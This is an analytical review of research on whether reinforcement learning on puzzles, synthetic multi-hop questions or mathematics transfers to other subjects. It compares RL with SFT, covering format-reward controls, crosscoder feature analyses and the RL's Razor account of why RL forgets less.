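Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, give the strongest case for transfer from puzzles to mathematics. They trained a model on four kinds of grid puzzle, such as Bridges, in which the player connects islands according to the numbers on them. The starting model, an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 3 with 7 billion parameters, could solve almost none of the puzzles, so they first fine-tuned it on correct solutions from a DeepSeek model. They then applied GSPO, an RL method related to GRPO. One version of the RL stage also gave correct attempts a bonus for reasoning that the fine-tuned model would have been unlikely to produce. Neither stage included mathematics problems.

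| | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.5 | 16.0 | 9.4 | 34.0 |
| After SFT on puzzles | 2.7 | 23.0 | 27.0 | 73.1 |
| After RL on puzzles | 2.8 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 75.4 |
| After RL with the bonus | 3.2 | 36.0 | 28.5 | 76.7 |

On OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad problems, the share the model solved within 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. On AIME, nearly all of the improvement came from SFT. Before SFT, the model's attempts at olympiad problems contained about three distinct reasoning steps and almost no checking. Afterwards they contained about 20 steps, including four checks. Training on the puzzle solutions seems to have taught the model to work through problems at length, as training on Countdown solutions did in Ren and colleagues' experiment.

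The evidence for RL's own contribution is weaker. Ordinary RL added six problems on OlymMATH-Hard, and the bonus added a net seven more, solving 16 that ordinary RL missed and missing nine that it solved. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. Maniparambil and colleagues also chose the saved copy that did best in mathematics, which tends to raise the 36% figure. On the 16 newly solved problems, only 24 of 512 attempts succeeded, so the model was far from reliable on them.

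An analysis of the reasoning steps suggests that ordinary RL made the model more likely to stick with its first approach. It raised the number of calculation steps per attempt from 4.6 to 8.1 and lengthened unbroken runs of calculating and checking. It also cut the number of tentative hypotheses by 70% and the number of abandoned approaches by 80%. Sticking with the first approach works when that approach is usually right, as it increasingly was on the training puzzles, but on olympiad problems the first approach is often wrong. The bonus partly restored the model's tendency to try out hypotheses and change approach.

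### Stories with no real facts

*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can learn to link facts without learning the facts themselves. Programs generated the training questions, which are about fictional people or invented quantities. In one, the model has to name the nephew of the friend of the person whose hobby is birdwatching. The test questions are about the real world, and the model has to combine information from several paragraphs in the prompt to answer them. Training and test questions share no facts, so a model can't improve by memorising the training material.

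RL on each of four such datasets, including knights-and-knaves puzzles, improved results on all five real-world tests. The table shows F1 scores on HotpotQA, one of those tests, after training on synthetic arithmetic problems. F1 measures how well an answer overlaps with the correct one, from 0 to 1. In the format run, the reward depended only on whether the model put an answer between the required markers.

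| Model | Before | RL, format only | SFT on worked solutions | RL on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Format explains little of RL's gain for the smaller Qwen3 model. Kabra and colleagues say this is true of both Qwen3 models, but for the larger one the format reward alone produced 0.05 of the 0.07 gain. Each score has a standard error of 0.02, so the remaining 0.02 could be chance. The format reward alone also raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's score from 0.02 to 0.43.

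Kabra and colleagues also examined questions with known intermediate answers. As RL progressed, the models' written reasoning contained more of the correct intermediate answers, although the reward depended only on the final one. This is consistent with the models getting better at linking facts, but they may just have written more and therefore mentioned more names.

SFT on program-written solutions raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on new synthetic problems from 14% to 77% but slightly lowered its HotpotQA score. SFT on rigid solutions had similarly narrow effects in the ScaleLogic experiment. Gains transferred much better when Ren et al. and Maniparambil et al. trained models on long, varied solutions.

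### What could reconcile the results

One explanation is that subjects share operations. Hu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 solve up to 100 problems from each test, and GPT-4o labelled each step as planning, calculation, checking and so on. They then compared the mix of steps using the Jeffreys divergence, which is zero when two mixes are identical:

divergence = Σ (p − q) × log(p / q)

Here p and q are the shares of one kind of step in the two subjects. The divergence was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and the knowledge subjects, and 0.69 between programming and the knowledge subjects. The low value for mathematics and programming matches the easy transfer between them. The divergence doesn't explain the one-way transfer from logic to mathematics, because it is the same in both directions.

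Pretraining could explain why gains carry over from logic puzzles to mathematics more readily than the other way around. If a model has already learned a lot of mathematics but uses it badly, practice at almost any reasoning task could help it use that knowledge. But practice in mathematics can't bring out a method for solving knights-and-knaves puzzles that the model never learned well.

Gains also depend on what the starting model already does. Hu and colleagues trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned to reason at length from DeepSeek-R1, and its mathematics score rose by only about 3 points. Yang and colleagues saw much larger gains starting from a base model, as did Maniparambil and colleagues with a model that wrote very short solutions. Learning to write longer solutions, or to give answers in the expected form, can help in many subjects at once, but a model that already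 does both has much less to gain this way.

### Looking inside the models

Test scores can't show whether the same internal change helps in several subjects. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for such a change in Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained each model on the same 47,000 mathematics problems, once with GRPO, an RL method, and once with SFT. The SFT runs also used solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, although the researchers describe the data as identical. The learning rate was 50 times higher in SFT than in RL, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

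As a model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. This list is roughly a sum of a few recurring patterns, called features. Two separately trained models may encode the same feature differently, so Shi and colleagues used a *sparse crosscoder* to match features between them. This small network converts both models' activations for the same token into one shared list of features, then reconstructs each model's activations from that list. A penalty keeps most features at zero for any given token.

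The crosscoder learns a separate output vector for each feature in each model. If a feature matters only in the trained model, its vector for the starting model will be close to zero. Shi and colleagues therefore compute

specificity = size of trained model's vector / (size of starting model's vector + size of trained model's vector)

A value of 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, and a value near 1 means it's almost unique to the trained model. In both trained models, most features were near 0.5. SFT produced many features above 0.8 and left some that only the starting model used. RL produced few at either extreme. A second crosscoder that aligned all three models at once gave the same result, as did a repeat with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

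Shi and colleagues report that the new features from SFT stabilize early, while the features most specific to RL keep changing. This finding is less certain because they trained a separate crosscoder for each of five points in training, and they note that separately trained crosscoders may learn entirely different sets of features. RL also produces few distinctive features, so small fluctuations could easily reorder the top 50.

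### Switching features on and off

Shi and colleagues looked for features behind RL's gains outside mathematics. They took five tests of science, medicine and common sense and selected the questions that the starting model got wrong and the RL model got right. They kept only the features that, on all five tests, were more active in the RL model at the last token of these questions. This left 50 features for Qwen3-4B and 16 for Qwen2.5-7B.

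Setting these features to zero in the RL models made them fail 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Setting the features to a high value in the starting models made those models solve 12% to 56%. The features had similar effects on two tests that were not used to choose them. Shi and colleagues conclude that a small set of features controls how well the model generalises across tasks.

However, these effects are hard to interpret because of how the questions were selected. The RL model began with every selected question right and the starting model with every one wrong, so any disturbance could only lower the RL model's score and raise the starting model's. On a question with four choices, a model that switches from a wrong answer to another at random will be right a third of the time. PIQA, one of the two additional tests, has only two choices per question, so every switch from a wrong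 answer produces a right one. The gains there were 28% and 33%. Shi and colleagues report no comparison with an equal number of randomly chosen features, which would show how much an arbitrary disturbance changes the answers.

Another possibility is that the features only help the model choose and state an option, rather than reason in general. All the tests were multiple-choice, and the features are active in every subject at the last token of the question, where the model is about to answer.

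### Why on-policy training forgets less

The finding that RL changes fewer features agrees with the results of Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) in *RL's Razor*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, then tested its older abilities. They trained dozens of versions with different settings to compare SFT and RL at the same level of success on the new task. At that level, the RL models kept their older abilities nearly unchanged, while the SFT models lost some of them.

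The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's responses on the *new* task had moved from those of the starting model. They measured this with the KL divergence:

divergence = Σ p₀ × log(p₀ / p)

where p₀ and p are the probabilities of a response before and after training. In the language models, a curve based on this number explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image network it explained 96%, while the size of the change in the network's weights explained at most 58%.

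The image network had to respond to a picture of an even digit by naming any even digit, so it could succeed in many ways. Suppose it starts by naming 2 with probability 60%, 4 with probability 20%, and odd digits otherwise. If RL reinforces the correct answers in proportion to their starting probabilities, the network ends up naming 2 with probability 75% and 4 with probability 25%. SFT on labels that always say 4 would also make it fully correct, but would move it much further from its starting probabilities. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, RL finds the correct solution closest to the starting model. Their proof measures distance with p and p₀ swapped, which gives log(1/0.8) = 0.22 for the RL solution and log(1/0.2) = 1.61 for the SFT solution. The swapped measure predicted forgetting almost as well in the image network (93%).

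Shenfeld and colleagues also found that GRPO's advantage over SFT in forgetting came from training on the model's own text rather than from learning from wrong attempts. A model trained only on its own correct attempts, sampled afresh as training went on, forgot about as little as with GRPO. A method that used wrong answers written by another model caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

SFT can also cause little forgetting if its data keep the model close to its starting point. In the image network, SFT on the correct labels closest to the starting model's outputs caused even less forgetting than RL. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found that SFT caused much less forgetting when the model generated new training text at every pass, but that using text generated only once, by the starting model, wasn't enough.

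RL can still cause forgetting. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on science and then on mathematics, its GPQA score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%, about the level of guessing. Trained in the opposite order, the model reached 40.8% in science and kept its mathematics score.

### Keeping an ability and gaining one

*RL's Razor* explains how a model can learn mathematics without getting worse at other things, but not why learning mathematics would make it better at them. In the paper's experiment, training a model on its own correct attempts was enough to preserve its old abilities, but similar training in the string-function experiment wasn't enough to teach a model to combine skills in new ways.

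Ren and colleagues point out that many comparisons of SFT and RL measure whether training damages existing abilities, not whether it adds new ones. An average across subjects can hide the difference between the two. The table splits RL's lead over SFT on Shi and colleagues' five general tests into how much SFT lost and how much RL gained.

| Model | Before | After SFT | After RL | RL's lead | Lost by SFT | Gained by RL |
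|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.7 | 40.8 | 55.6 | 14.8 | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.0 | 32.6 | 47.8 | 15.3 | 5.4 | 9.9 |

RL scores about 15 points higher than SFT in both rows, but for Qwen2.5-7B nearly all of the gap comes from SFT making the model worse. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, this model scored 77.6% before either method was applied, 30.1% after SFT and 76.1% after RL, so RL preserved the ability without improving it.

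RL improved Qwen3-4B-Base's scores, but about three fifths of the gain came from CommonsenseQA. Before RL, the model scored 20.1% on that test, about the 20% expected from guessing among its five choices. Training on mathematics problems is unlikely to have taught the model common sense, so it probably already contained the information needed for many of the answers but wasn't selecting them. On the three tests other than CommonsenseQA and SciQ (a set of science questions), RL added 2.6 points on average.

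Transfer is hard to measure whether training starts from an instruction-tuned model or a base model. An instruction-tuned model has more abilities that training can damage, so a method that preserves them looks better at generalising. A base model often answers badly at first, so its scores can rise a lot without any new reasoning.

The clearest evidence that models gain an ability comes from experiments that include a comparison run rewarding only format. Qwen3-0.6B gained 0.12 on HotpotQA from RL on synthetic arithmetic, but only 0.02 when rewarded for format alone. In ScaleLogic, scores on tasks outside the training data also rose when the reward was for correct answers, but not when it was for format. These comparisons don't rule out that longer reasoning contributed to the gains, because a format reward gives a model no reason to reason for longer.
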